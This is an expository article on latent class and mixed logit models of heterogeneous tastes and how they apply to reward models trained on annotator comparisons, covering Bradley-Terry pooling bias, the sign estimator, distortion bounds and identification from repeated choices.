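# Latent class and mixed logit models of differing tastes, and their use for language-model annotators

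## Random utility, the logit formula and two ways to let tastes differ

Discrete choice models are statistical models of how people pick one option from a finite set, such as a way of getting to work, a brand of ketchup or a college. Economists, psychologists and market researchers use them to infer what people value from their choices, and then to predict what people would choose if a price changed or a new option appeared. These models assign each option a number for each person, called its utility, and assume that the person picks the option whose utility plus a random error is highest. The early versions that researchers could compute gave everybody the same tastes, so two commuters facing the same fares and travel times could choose differently only by chance. Since about 1980, researchers in marketing and transport have developed two ways of dropping that assumption. Latent class models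 place each person in one of a few unobserved groups, each with its own tastes, while mixed logit models let tastes vary continuously across the population.

Developers of language models now collect data of the same form. An annotator reads two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from many such picks to score each answer. In the Stanford lecture slides *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo equates "utility" in choice models with "reward" in machine learning. Koyejo also observes that most machine-learning applications pool everyone's choices into one model, although differences between individuals may matter.

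### From utility to the logit formula

Suppose person $n$ faces $J$ options. Train (2003), in *Logit*, splits the utility of option $j$ into two parts,

$$U_{nj} = V_{nj} + \varepsilon_{nj},$$

where the researcher knows $V_{nj}$ up to some parameters, and $\varepsilon_{nj}$ collects everything the researcher cannot see and treats as random. (In this notation $U$ already contains the error; "utility" without qualification means $V$ from here on.) Usually $V$ is a weighted sum of the option's attributes, $V_{nj} = \sum_k \beta_k x_{njk}$. Each weight $\beta_k$ is a taste coefficient: the change in utility from one more unit of attribute $k$, with the other attributes held fixed. Market researchers who run conjoint studies, in which respondents choose among made-up products, call the same quantity a partworth.

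The idea of a random utility goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 imagined a subject drawing a fresh scale of values before each judgement. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that this is formally the same as an experimenter drawing people at random from a population with fixed but differing utilities and offering each of them one choice. So if each person chooses only once, the same formula applies whether the randomness is within people or between them. Much of the later work on differing tastes is an attempt to separate these two sources of randomness.

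To get probabilities out of the model, one has to say how the errors behave. The logit assumes that they are independent across options and follow the Gumbel (or type I extreme value) distribution, a lopsided bell curve with cumulative distribution $F(\varepsilon) = \exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$. Drop the subscript $n$ and suppose for a moment that the error on option $i$ equals $t$. Option $i$ wins if every other error satisfies $\varepsilon_j < t + V_i - V_j$. Because the errors are independent, the probability of this is a product of $F$'s. Averaging over $t$, whose density is $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$, gives

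$$P_i = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t}) \prod_{j \neq i} \exp\!\left(-e^{-(t + V_i - V_j)}\right) dt = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t} \exp\!\left(-e^{-t} S\right) dt,$$

with $S = \sum_j e^{V_j - V_i}$, the sum now running over all options including $i$. Substituting $w = e^{-t}$ turns the last integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-wS}\,dw = 1/S$, so that

$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}.$$

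Take a commuter with a taste coefficient of −0.05 per minute of travel and −0.40 per dollar of cost.

| Option | Minutes | Cost | Utility $V$ | $e^V$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20 | $6 | −3.4 | 0.033 | 24% |
| Bus | 40 | $2 | −2.8 | 0.061 | 44% |
| Tram | 30 | $4 | −3.1 | 0.045 | 32% |

Dividing the time coefficient by the cost coefficient gives the amount this commuter would pay to save a minute, which is 0.05/0.40 dollars, or 12.5 cents. This equals $7.50 an hour.

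The formula came before this derivation. According to Train, R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities, and Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that the axiom is consistent with utility maximisation. Train credits Anthony Marley with showing that extreme value errors lead to the logit, and Daniel McFadden with proving the converse in 1974, that the logit formula holds only if the errors have that distribution. In an early application, which McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine in 2002, he used logit models to forecast the share of work trips that would go by BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. His forecast was 6.3%, the official one was about 15%, and the actual share was 6.2%.

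### Two options, and what choices leave undetermined

With only two options the formula reduces to

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{V_1}}{e^{V_1} + e^{V_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_1 - V_2)}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons. Most reward models use this equation with one substitution: a neural network's score for an answer, given the prompt, takes the place of $\sum_k \beta_k x_k$. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual picks as probable as possible. If one answer scores two points above another, the model gives it an 88% chance of winning the comparison. Nobody writes down a list of attributes, so there are no taste coefficients to read off, but the assumptions about the error are those of the logit, and so is the assumption that one utility function serves for everybody.

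Only differences in utility enter the formula. Adding 10 to the utility of all three ways of commuting changes none of the probabilities. A commuter's age or income is the same whichever option the commuter picks, so it drops out unless it affects the utility of some options more than others. For the same reason, a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Adding a constant to the scores of all the answers under a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, doesn't change the fit to the comparisons.

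The size of the error is also arbitrary. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, writes the formula with a scale parameter $\mu$, which is larger when the error varies less:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\mu V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mu V_j}}.$$

Only the products $\mu\beta_k$ affect the probabilities. Doubling every taste coefficient and halving $\mu$ leaves the data equally likely, so researchers set $\mu$ to 1 and estimate the coefficients. Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even though it cannot be identified from the data. If the commuter's two coefficients double while the error stays fixed, the probabilities become 16% for the car, 54% for the bus and 30% for the tram. The commuter still values an hour at $7.50 but chooses the best option more consistently. Across a population, a difference in consistency is therefore easy to mistake for a difference in taste.

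### Independence from irrelevant alternatives

The ratio of two logit probabilities is $P_i/P_k = e^{V_i - V_k}$, because the denominators cancel. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on what else is available. This property is called independence from irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and Luce started from it as an axiom. If the tram line closes, the model predicts that its riders will split between car and bus in the existing proportion of 24 to 44, which brings the car's share to 35%.

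Under the logit, the odds between two options stay the same when another option is added. This is sometimes reasonable and sometimes plainly wrong. McFadden gives the example of a bicycle and a pony. Suppose people divide evenly between the two, and then a second bicycle is offered that differs from the first only in colour. We would expect about half of them to still choose the pony and the rest to split between the bicycles. The logit instead predicts a third for each option, because the odds between the pony and the first bicycle must stay even and the two bicycles are equally attractive. Gerard Debreu had already raised this objection in 1960. Changing the error distribution does not fix the problem if the model still ranks options by average utility alone and ignores which options resemble each other.

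The problem can arise even when annotators only ever see two answers at a time, because IIA also links the odds for different pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo treat IIA as a central theme of their textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025). They trace its use in Elo ratings and in direct preference optimisation (a way of training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model), and identify differences between people as its main limitation.

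### Averaging over tastes

Allowing people's tastes to differ corrects the prediction in the pony example. In this version, half the population likes machines and gets a utility of 4 from any bicycle and 0 from the pony, while the other half likes animals and has these utilities reversed. Each person's choices still follow a logit, including IIA. The population divides evenly between one bicycle and the pony. Adding a second bicycle lowers the pony's share only from 50% to 49%, because almost everyone who takes the new bicycle would otherwise have taken the old one.

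The same population also violates the Bradley-Terry rule that, among three options, the odds in two of the pairwise comparisons determine the odds in the third. If the second bicycle is improved by one unit of utility for everybody, it beats the first bicycle 73% of the time, while the first bicycle beats the pony 50% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to those two comparisons would predict that the better bicycle beats the pony 73% of the time, but the true figure is 52%. The improvement changes few choices between the bicycle and the pony because people who like animals still mostly choose the pony, and people who like machines would mostly have chosen the bicycle anyway.

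McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, give the general form. Suppose one person makes choices $i_1, \dots, i_T$ from $T$ successive sets of options, and write $L_t(i_t; \beta)$ for the logit probability of choice $t$ given taste coefficients $\beta$. The probability of the whole sequence is

$$P(i_1, \dots, i_T) = \int \left[ \prod_{t=1}^{T} L_t(i_t; \beta) \right] dG(\beta \mid \theta).$$

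Here $G$ is the mixing distribution, which is the distribution of tastes over the population, and $\theta$ contains its parameters, such as a mean and a covariance matrix. Given a person's tastes, the errors are independent across choices, so the probability of the person's sequence of choices is the product of the probabilities of each choice. The researcher does not know the person's tastes, so they average this product over $G$.

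The product's position inside the integral matters when the same person makes several choices. Suppose half of all annotators pick the longer of two answers 90% of the time, and the other half pick it 10% of the time. In a single comparison, a randomly chosen annotator picks the longer answer with probability 50%, the same as if every annotator chose at random. In two comparisons, the probability that the same annotator picks the longer answer both times is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01, or 41%, compared with 25% if every annotator chose at random. The difference between the two groups appears in the correlation between one person's choices, so detecting it requires panel data, meaning several choices from each identified person.

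What remains is to choose $G$. If it puts all its weight on a few points $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_C$, with shares $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_C$ that add up to one, the integral becomes a sum:

$$P(i_1, \dots, i_T) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c \prod_{t=1}^{T} L_t(i_t; \beta_c).$$

This is the latent class model, and in marketing the classes are called segments. If $G$ has a continuous density, the result is what most researchers mean by mixed logit. The usual density is a normal, but a lognormal is common for coefficients that should have the same sign for everyone, such as dislike of a higher price. The two versions can need similar numbers of parameters. With five attributes, a three-class model has 17 (five coefficients in each class and two free shares), and a normal distribution with all its correlations has 20. But they describe the population differently. A three-class model has exactly three kinds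 of people with nobody in between, while a normal distribution has a single peak and no separate groups.

### Where the models came from

In 1976, McFadden wrote down the continuous version, the integral of a logit over a density of tastes, before anyone could use it. He included it in a list of unsolved problems and asked whether some plausible density would give a closed form or at least make the probabilities easy to compute. The rival model at the time, with normal errors and normal tastes, was impractical for more than four or five options.

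According to *Mixed Logit* (Train, 2012), the first applications of the mixed logit model were apparently two 1980 studies of car demand, one by Boyd and Mellman and the other by Cardell and Dunbar. Both reduced the computation by using market shares. Their explanatory variables did not differ from buyer to buyer, so they had to evaluate the integral only once for the whole market rather than for each person in a sample. Later studies of individual customers used only one or two random coefficients, few enough for ordinary numerical integration. Researchers could not give many coefficients a distribution at once until the 1990s, when computers became faster and simulation methods improved.

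In marketing, the discrete version became prominent first. Kamakura and Russell (1989), in *A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure*, divided a market into segments that differed in brand preference and price sensitivity. They used the model to study competition between national brands and stores' private labels in one product category. They objected that earlier work, which commonly described markets by patterns of brand switching, typically ignored how prices affected switching.

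Hierarchical Bayes came to marketing in the 1990s, through papers such as Allenby and Lenk's on household purchases in 1994 and Allenby and Rossi's *Marketing Models of Consumer Heterogeneity* in 1999. Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch (2005), in *Hierarchical Bayes Models*, describe the problem it addressed: firms want to treat customers as individuals, but marketing data cover many people with too few observations on each to estimate anybody's preferences separately. A hierarchical model has one part for how a given person chooses and another for how people differ, and the second part supplies information about a person's preferences that their own choices don't. This is the mixture formula again, most often with a normal $G$. The estimation was new, and it became feasible in the early 1990s with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that replace intractable integrals with long runs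 of simple random draws.

### How general the mixture is

McFadden and Train proved that the mixture can get as close as one likes to any random utility model. Their theorem covers people who maximise a bounded, continuous utility that depends on the observed attributes of the options, the observed characteristics of the person, and unobserved features of both. It requires that the observed variables range over bounded, closed sets, that the number of options has an upper limit, that no two options are observationally identical, and that ties have probability zero. Then for any tolerance, however small, there is a mixed logit whose choice probabilities lie within that tolerance of the true ones, for every kind of person and every set of options. (Their "mixed logit" includes latent class models.)

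The proof first approximates the true utility with a polynomial in the observed variables, whose coefficients depend on the unobserved ones. On a bounded set, this approximation can be as close as desired. The proof then adds Gumbel errors so small that they almost never change which option has the highest utility. McFadden had reported a version of this second step in 1976, crediting the suggestion to Antti Talvitie.

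In the proof, the variables in the approximating model are functions of the attributes, and these functions may be complicated. Users of mixed logit sometimes cite the theorem to support a model with plain attributes and normally distributed coefficients, but the theorem does not cover that case. If people like answers of medium length but differ over what counts as medium, no distribution of coefficients on length alone will reproduce their choices. The model also needs a term such as length squared.

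Random utility models are a wide class, but they cannot account for every pattern of paired comparisons. If three equal groups of annotators rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single Bradley-Terry model can produce such a cycle, but a mixture can. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so the three probabilities can never add up to more than 2 in any mix of people. If the three are equal, none can exceed two thirds. If 80% of choices favoured A over B, 80% B over C, and 80% C over A, no distribution of tastes would account for them, and one would have to look for a cause in how the comparisons were made.

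One limit McFadden and Train acknowledge is that their result gives no practical guidance on choosing a parsimonious mixing family, or on how many terms an acceptable approximation needs. They find some reassurance in simulation studies where simple families, including latent class models with relatively few classes, captured quite complex patterns of difference. Applied researchers still face this problem, and Yuan, You and Boyle start *A guide to heterogeneity features captured by parametric and nonparametric mixing distributions* from the complaint that there is little guidance on how to select the distribution.

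The second limit concerns estimation. A good approximation exists, but the data may not identify it, meaning that other parameter values could have produced the same distribution of data. This happens with the annotators who split over longer answers. If each makes only one comparison, two opposed camps produce the same data as a population that chooses by coin toss. Estimates can also grow without bound. If the chosen mixture describes people's utilities exactly, with no Gumbel error left over, the fit keeps improving as the coefficients grow, so no finite estimate is best. McFadden and Train consider unbounded estimates rare in practice, because any model a researcher writes down will almost certainly miss something, which the error term then has to account for.

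## Deciding whether one pooled model is enough

A pooled model fits one set of taste coefficients to everyone's choices. It is quick to estimate, needs no record of who made which choice, and is accurate enough for some questions. But it can match the overall choice shares exactly and still be wrong about which option people would switch to if theirs disappeared, or about their average tastes.

### Substitution

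Suppose half of a city's travellers mostly use public transport and the other half mostly drive.

| | Bus | Train | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public transport users | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Drivers | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Everyone | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Without the train, pooled logit | 33% | – | 67% |
| Without the train, two groups | 44% | – | 56% |

A pooled logit fits the shares of 25%, 25% and 50% exactly, so checking its fit would not reveal a problem. If the train closes, IIA means that the model divides the train's riders between bus and car in the ratio 25 to 50, which raises the bus's share to 33%. IIA also holds within each group, but the ratio of bus to car differs between the groups. The bus gets 0.45/0.55, or 82%, of the public transport users and 0.05/0.95, or 5%, of the drivers, which averages to 44%. The pooled model therefore predicts 8 new bus passengers per 100 travellers, when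 the bus company would actually get 18 or 19.

The two groups need not match anything in the data. *Flexible Discrete Choice Structures* gives the example of travellers who value all public transport because it lets them socialise. This preference raises the utility of both bus and train, so their errors are not independent. If researchers could measure the preference, they could include it in $V$ and keep the plain logit.

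### Average tastes

A reward model should give high scores to answers that people like on average. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that a pooled model can get the sign of the average utility wrong. In one version of their example, 70% of people value an answer at +1 relative to the alternative, and 30% value it at −4. Mean utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the alternative is better on average. But the majority choose the answer 73.1% of the time and the minority 1.8%, so it wins 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 1.8%, or about 52%, of comparisons. A pooled model converts this into a utility of +0.07 and ranks the answer above the alternative.

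This happens because the logistic curve flattens at low utilities. Lowering a person's utility for the answer from −1 to −4 reduces their probability of choosing it from 27% to 2%, and further dislike can reduce it by at most 2 more points. If the minority valued the answer at −100, mean utility would be −29.3, but the answer would still win 51% of comparisons.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the goal. Someone who believes in majority rule would accept the pooled ranking. Aouad and colleagues defend average utility with a 1955 theorem of John Harsanyi, which derives a sum of individual utilities from axioms about rational choice under risk. They note that the theorem concerns lotteries, while their own utilities are for outcomes without risk. Averaging requires that a unit of utility mean the same for everyone, which the example assumes by giving everyone errors of the same size.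 If people in the minority merely choose more consistently, −4 overstates how much they dislike the answer.

### Who counts for less

With many comparisons and several attributes, the pooled estimate turns out to be a weighted average of people's tastes. Let $x$ be the difference in attributes between two answers and $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ the logistic function, so that a person with coefficients $\beta$ picks the first answer with probability $\sigma(x^\top\beta)$. Pooled fitting looks for the single vector $b$ that maximises the likelihood. With unlimited data, setting the derivative to zero gives

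$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\sigma(x^\top b)\,x\right] = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathbb{E}_\beta[\sigma(x^\top\beta)]\,x\right].$$

Aouad and colleagues now assume that the attribute differences follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For such an $x$, Stein's lemma says that $\mathbb{E}[g(x)\,x] = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)]$ for any smooth function $g$ that does not grow too fast. The gradient of $\sigma(x^\top\beta)$ is $\sigma'(x^\top\beta)\,\beta$. Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ leaves

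$$b \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_\beta[w(\beta)\,\beta], \qquad w(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\sigma'(x^\top\beta)\right].$$

The weight $w(\beta)$ is the average variance of that person's choices, because $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no choice with probability $\sigma$. People who are unsure therefore get more weight than people who are sure. If the attribute differences are independent standard normals, a person whose coefficient vector has length 1 gets a weight of 0.21, and one whose vector has length 4 gets 0.09. For long vectors, the weight is roughly inversely proportional to the length, so the product $w(\beta)\beta$ levels off at a length of about 0.4. People with extremely strong tastes therefore still contribute to the estimate, although Aouad and colleagues say they drop out.

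Another of their examples has two attributes, which can be labeled accuracy and length. Half of the annotators put a coefficient of 2 on accuracy and −1 on length, and the other half put 0 on accuracy and 1 on length. The average coefficient is therefore 1 on accuracy and 0 on length. With independent standard normal attribute differences, however, pooled fitting gives length a positive coefficient, 23% as large as that on accuracy, so a developer would conclude that people want longer answers. This happens because accuracy often decides the choices of the annotators who dislike length, so their dislike changes fewer choices than the other half's liking does.

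A larger network does not remove the difficulty. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a pooled reward model's excess loss into two parts: the loss from information its features discard, and the loss from fitting a single score to preferences that may form cycles. Richer features discard less information but can expose more cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. With unlimited data, extra features could not raise the lowest achievable loss, because the model could leave them unused. The increase beyond the intermediate number must therefore come from limited data or imperfect training.

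### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues' remedy assumes that tastes are symmetric around their mean, so any deviation is as common as its opposite. If two answers have equal mean utility, then for everyone who prefers one by some amount, someone else prefers the other by the same amount, and each answer wins half the time. Raising one answer's mean utility makes everyone more likely to choose it. Under this assumption, the answer that wins more than half of the comparisons between the two therefore has the higher mean utility.

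The sign estimator therefore selects the utility function that agrees with the most observed choices. Standard training instead minimises cross-entropy, which also rewards matching how often each answer wins. Symmetry holds in the accuracy-and-length example. Annotators split evenly between two equally accurate answers of different length, so the sign estimator sets the coefficient on length to zero.

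Symmetry holds for the mixed logit with normal coefficients, but not for the case that motivated the method. In that case, 70% of people are at +1 and 30% are at −4, so the deviations from the mean of −0.5 are +1.5 and −3.5. The answer wins 52% of comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it first, as pooled fitting does.

With linear utility, the estimator recovers the direction of the mean coefficients but not their size, and it needs attribute differences that vary continuously around zero. Direction is enough for tuning a language model, because the size can be absorbed into the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Maximising the number of agreements is harder than minimising cross-entropy because the number changes in jumps, so Aouad and colleagues replace each jump with a smooth curve that they steepen during training.

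Econometricians call this approach the maximum score estimator. According to *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), Kim and Pollard showed in 1990 that its error falls with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons, rather than the four times needed at the usual square-root rate. Horowitz's smoothed version of 1992 converges faster if the choice probabilities are smooth enough.

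To test the method, Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people by giving GPT-4o-mini summaries of real people's answers to a long survey. For 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they extracted the probability that each simulated person would prefer one answer to the other. They fitted 2,880 coefficients per person and treated the average of the 200 coefficient vectors as the truth. The pooled estimate pointed 63 degrees away from this average and disagreed with its rankings 12% of the time, compared with 41 degrees and 8% for the sign estimate. The sign estimator also beat latent class fits with two, three and five classes.

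The simulation did not impose symmetry, which is encouraging. But 41 degrees is still a large error, and with so many coefficients some of it may come from sampling. Multiplying the variance of tastes by twelve raised the errors to 74 and 50 degrees. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human-feedback datasets, where the method predicted preferences more accurately than standard fitting.

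### What single choices cannot reveal

No estimator can recover average utility in every population if each person makes only one comparison. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove this by counterexample in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They let utilities lie between 0 and 1 and multiply them by the scale parameter $\mu$ before applying the logistic function. Suppose $\mu = 5$, 20% of people give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, and the remaining 80% give A a utility of 0 and every other answer 0.1. A's average utility is 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others. A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the 20% nearly always choose it and the 80% are almost indifferent. The other answers also split evenly among themselves. If the shares are adjusted to make every win rate exactly 50%, even infinitely many comparisons, one per person, cannot distinguish A from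 the other answers.

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\mu) = \frac{\mu}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\mu}}{1-e^{-\mu}},$$

which is 1.08 for $\mu = 1$, 2.5 for $\mu = 5$ and 5.0 for $\mu = 10$. This does not contradict the result for the sign estimator, since symmetry rules out a small group with strong tastes facing a large group with weak ones.

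Nash learning from human feedback attains this bound. It chooses a probability distribution over answers that no other permitted distribution beats on average in pairwise comparisons. A pooled Bradley-Terry model can do worse. When it can give each answer its own score, it ranks answers by the share of their comparisons they win, known as the Borda count, so the ranking depends on which other answers each one was compared with. If the language model may choose any answer, its distortion is at most $D(\mu)^2$. If it must stay close to its original behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\mu$. In Gölz and colleagues' example, answers A and B are mostly compared with a popular answer C. A has a higher average utility than B, but a tiny minority that loves B lifts B's score above A's. The language model originally almost never produced C and can't move far towards it, so it has to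 choose between A and B, and it picks B.

Extra information about each choice can get around the impossibility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) derives an approximate correction that needs only two comparisons from the same person. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses one anonymous choice per person, along with the time it took. In its model, people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce fast choices. If everyone shares the same threshold, response times identify the average preference. Standard preference datasets do not yet record response times.

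Developers who know something about their users can also serve different answers to different groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) tried this with human ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per respondent. The mean distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

### A test for differing tastes

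McFadden and Train give a test that requires only a plain logit. First fit the pooled model and compute its choice probabilities $P_j$. For each attribute $t$ whose coefficient might vary, construct an artificial variable for every option $i$:

$$z_{ti} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_{ti} - \bar{x}_t\right)^2, \qquad \bar{x}_t = \sum_j P_j x_{tj}.$$

The analyst then adds these artificial variables to the logit, refits it, and uses a likelihood ratio test to check whether their coefficients are all zero. The degrees of freedom equal the number of artificial variables that are linearly independent of the original ones.

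The squares come from a Taylor expansion. If coefficient $t$ varies across people with a small variance $\lambda$, the population's probability of choosing option $i$ is approximately $P_i\,[1 + \lambda(z_{ti} - \bar{z}_t)]$, where $\bar{z}_t$ is the probability-weighted mean of $z_{tj}$. Adding $\lambda z_{ti}$ to the utility of each option gives the same approximation. Options with unusual values of an attribute are chosen more often than they would be if everyone had average tastes, because some people especially like those values.

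McFadden and Train applied the test to 4,654 Californians who each chose among six hypothetical vehicles running on petrol, methanol, natural gas or electricity. Adding 12 artificial variables raised the log-likelihood from −7391.83 to −7356.61. Twice the difference is 70.4, far above the 5% critical value of 21.0. They then fitted a mixed logit with six random coefficients suggested by the test, and all six varied significantly. But other combinations fitted as well or slightly better, so the test is better at detecting that tastes differ than at identifying which ones do. Since the artificial variables are squares, a curved response to an attribute could also lead the test to reject the pooled model.

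The test's main weakness is low power. In one simulation with 1,000 choices, half the people had a coefficient of 1.5 and the other half had −0.5. At the 5% level, the test detected this difference only 8% of the time. When half the people cared only about one attribute and half only about another, it detected the difference 40% of the time. McFadden and Train recommend a lenient significance level for a companion test of whether a mixed logit needs more random coefficients, and the same reasoning applies here.

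The test can also fail on paired comparisons. If two options' values of an attribute differ by $d$, the difference between their artificial variables is $\tfrac{1}{2}d^2(1-2P_1)$, which is zero when the pooled model predicts an even split. So if half the annotators like long answers and half like short ones, the test cannot detect this difference in taste.

### When pooling is acceptable

A pooled model is adequate for predicting overall choice shares when the options and the people stay the same. It often estimates average tastes well too. *logit choice model* (2019), a blog post that works through examples from Train's textbook, repeats Train's observation that the logit is fairly robust for this purpose. In both of McFadden and Train's simulations, the plain logit's coefficients were close to their expected values even though tastes varied.

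The vehicle data are less reassuring. Relative to the price coefficient, the coefficient on luggage space rose from 2.7 in the plain logit to 6.2 in the mixed logit with six random coefficients, although the coefficient on driving range was 1.9 in both. Aouad and colleagues give a condition under which pooling finds the right direction when attribute differences are independent and standard normal. The condition is that, among people with the same deviation along the mean direction, deviations in all other directions are symmetric around zero. For normally distributed tastes, this means that how strongly people hold the average preference is uncorrelated with their other tastes.

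Pooling also does little harm when nobody's preferences are strong, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero and everyone gets almost the same weight. When no one's utilities for any two answers differ by more than one unit, even the strongest preference gives only a 73% chance of choosing the better answer. In that case, Gölz and colleagues' bound on the distortion of pooled fitting is 1.17, provided the language model is free to choose any answer. With differences of up to five units, the bound is 6.4.

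## Checking that the data can reveal differences in taste

Before replacing a pooled model with a richer one, a researcher should check that the data could distinguish between them. In the divided population of annotators described earlier, half pick the longer answer, A, over the shorter one, B, with probability 0.9, and half do so with probability 0.1. If each person chooses once, their choices look the same as coin tosses. If each person chooses twice, independently, the two choices agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for coin tosses.

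Single choices between A and B therefore do not identify the distribution of tastes, and a larger sample does not fix this. The software may not give a warning either. A program set to fit two classes will usually return two classes, but their coefficients may depend only on where the search started.

### Disagreement between people and within them

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give the general form of the example. Let $p$ be the probability that a given person picks A, with mean $\bar p$ over the population. Two different people disagree with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and one person asked twice gives two different answers with probability $2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$. Subtracting gives

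$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

In the divided population this is 50% − 18% = 32%, twice the variance of 0.16. A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting this division with fewer than 20 people answering twice. If the two halves picked A 60% and 40% of the time, agreement would be 52% instead of 50%, and the same test would need about 4,900 people. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeated answers on a small calibration subset and leaving the rest of the data anonymous.

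The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once $p$ is fixed. Annotators who remember their first answer tend to repeat it, which looks like a stable taste. A habit of picking the response on the left also looks like a stable taste, unless the order changes between the two occasions.

Repeats also cannot separate people who waver from people who see no difference and pick at random because they have to choose. Letting people abstain separates the two groups. Saravanan and colleagues prove that abstentions identify the share of people without a preference, that repeats identify the persistent disagreement, and that neither can replace the other.

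Two choices per person reveal the variance of $p$ but not the shape of its distribution. Suppose 32% of people always pick A, 32% always pick B and 36% toss a coin. Two choices by the same person again agree 82% of the time, and even three choices per person would not distinguish this population from the one split between 0.9 and 0.1. Four choices would, because people divide them two and two 14% of the time in this population and 5% of the time in the other. In general, $d$ choices per person from the same pair reveal only the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$.

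### Letting the attributes vary

Researchers usually vary the options instead of asking the same question four times. If utility is a weighted sum of attributes, every new pair of options gives some information about the same coefficients.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that this is not enough when each person makes a single comparison. Suppose half the people have taste coefficients $\beta$ and the other half $-\beta$. Because $\sigma(v) + \sigma(-v) = 1$, every comparison splits evenly, whatever the attributes of the two answers. The same holds for any distribution of tastes symmetric around zero.

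A series expansion shows which information is missing. Let $x$ be the difference in attributes between the two answers. For small $x$, the first answer's average chance of winning is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(x^\top\beta)] = \frac12 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^\top\beta]}{4} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x^\top\beta)^3]}{48} + \cdots$$

Because only odd powers appear, single comparisons carry information about the mean of the tastes and their third moments, but not directly about their variance. A mixed logit with normal coefficients still produces a variance estimate. For one normal coefficient with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the third moment is $m^3 + 3ms^2$, so the program can calculate $s^2$ from the mean and the third moment if $m$ is not zero. This estimate depends entirely on the assumption of normality.

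Adding a third option restores the even powers. When $J$ options are equally attractive, the second derivative of an option's logit probability with respect to its own utility is $P(1-P)(1-2P)$, with $P = 1/J$. This is zero for two options and positive for three. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have lengths coded −1, 0 and 1, and half the people have a coefficient of 2 on length and half −2. Choices between any two answers still split evenly, but when people choose from all three, the medium answer gets only 12% of the choices, compared with 33% if nobody cared about length.

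Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove the general result that one choice per person identifies the entire mixing distribution, without assuming that it is normal or has any other particular shape. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem, it requires at least three options and attributes that vary continuously around the point where all the options are alike. The variation can be small, whereas related proofs had relied on an attribute with a very wide range.

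The theorem also requires that the moments of the taste distribution do not grow too fast. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions meet this condition, but the lognormal does not. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, failing it is not evidence against lognormal models.

Finally, people's tastes must be independent of the options they see. Randomly assigning prompts and answers to annotators ensures this. Independence is doubtful on a public site where users write their own prompts. Programmers, for example, may prefer short answers and also see different kinds of answers from everyone else.

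Two comparisons by the same person can substitute for a third option. The probability that someone picks the first answer both times involves the product $(x_1^\top\beta)(x_2^\top\beta)$, whose average over people depends on the variances and covariances of tastes. Products with higher odd powers supply the remaining even moments. So if the attributes in the two comparisons vary freely and the other conditions hold, two comparisons per person also identify the mixing distribution. The comparisons can use different prompts, as long as the person applies the same coefficients to both.

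Learning one particular person's coefficients requires far more data. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the comparisons must differ in at least as many independent directions as there are coefficients, and that the researcher must know the person's choice probability for each comparison. This is infeasible for a reward model with thousands of features.

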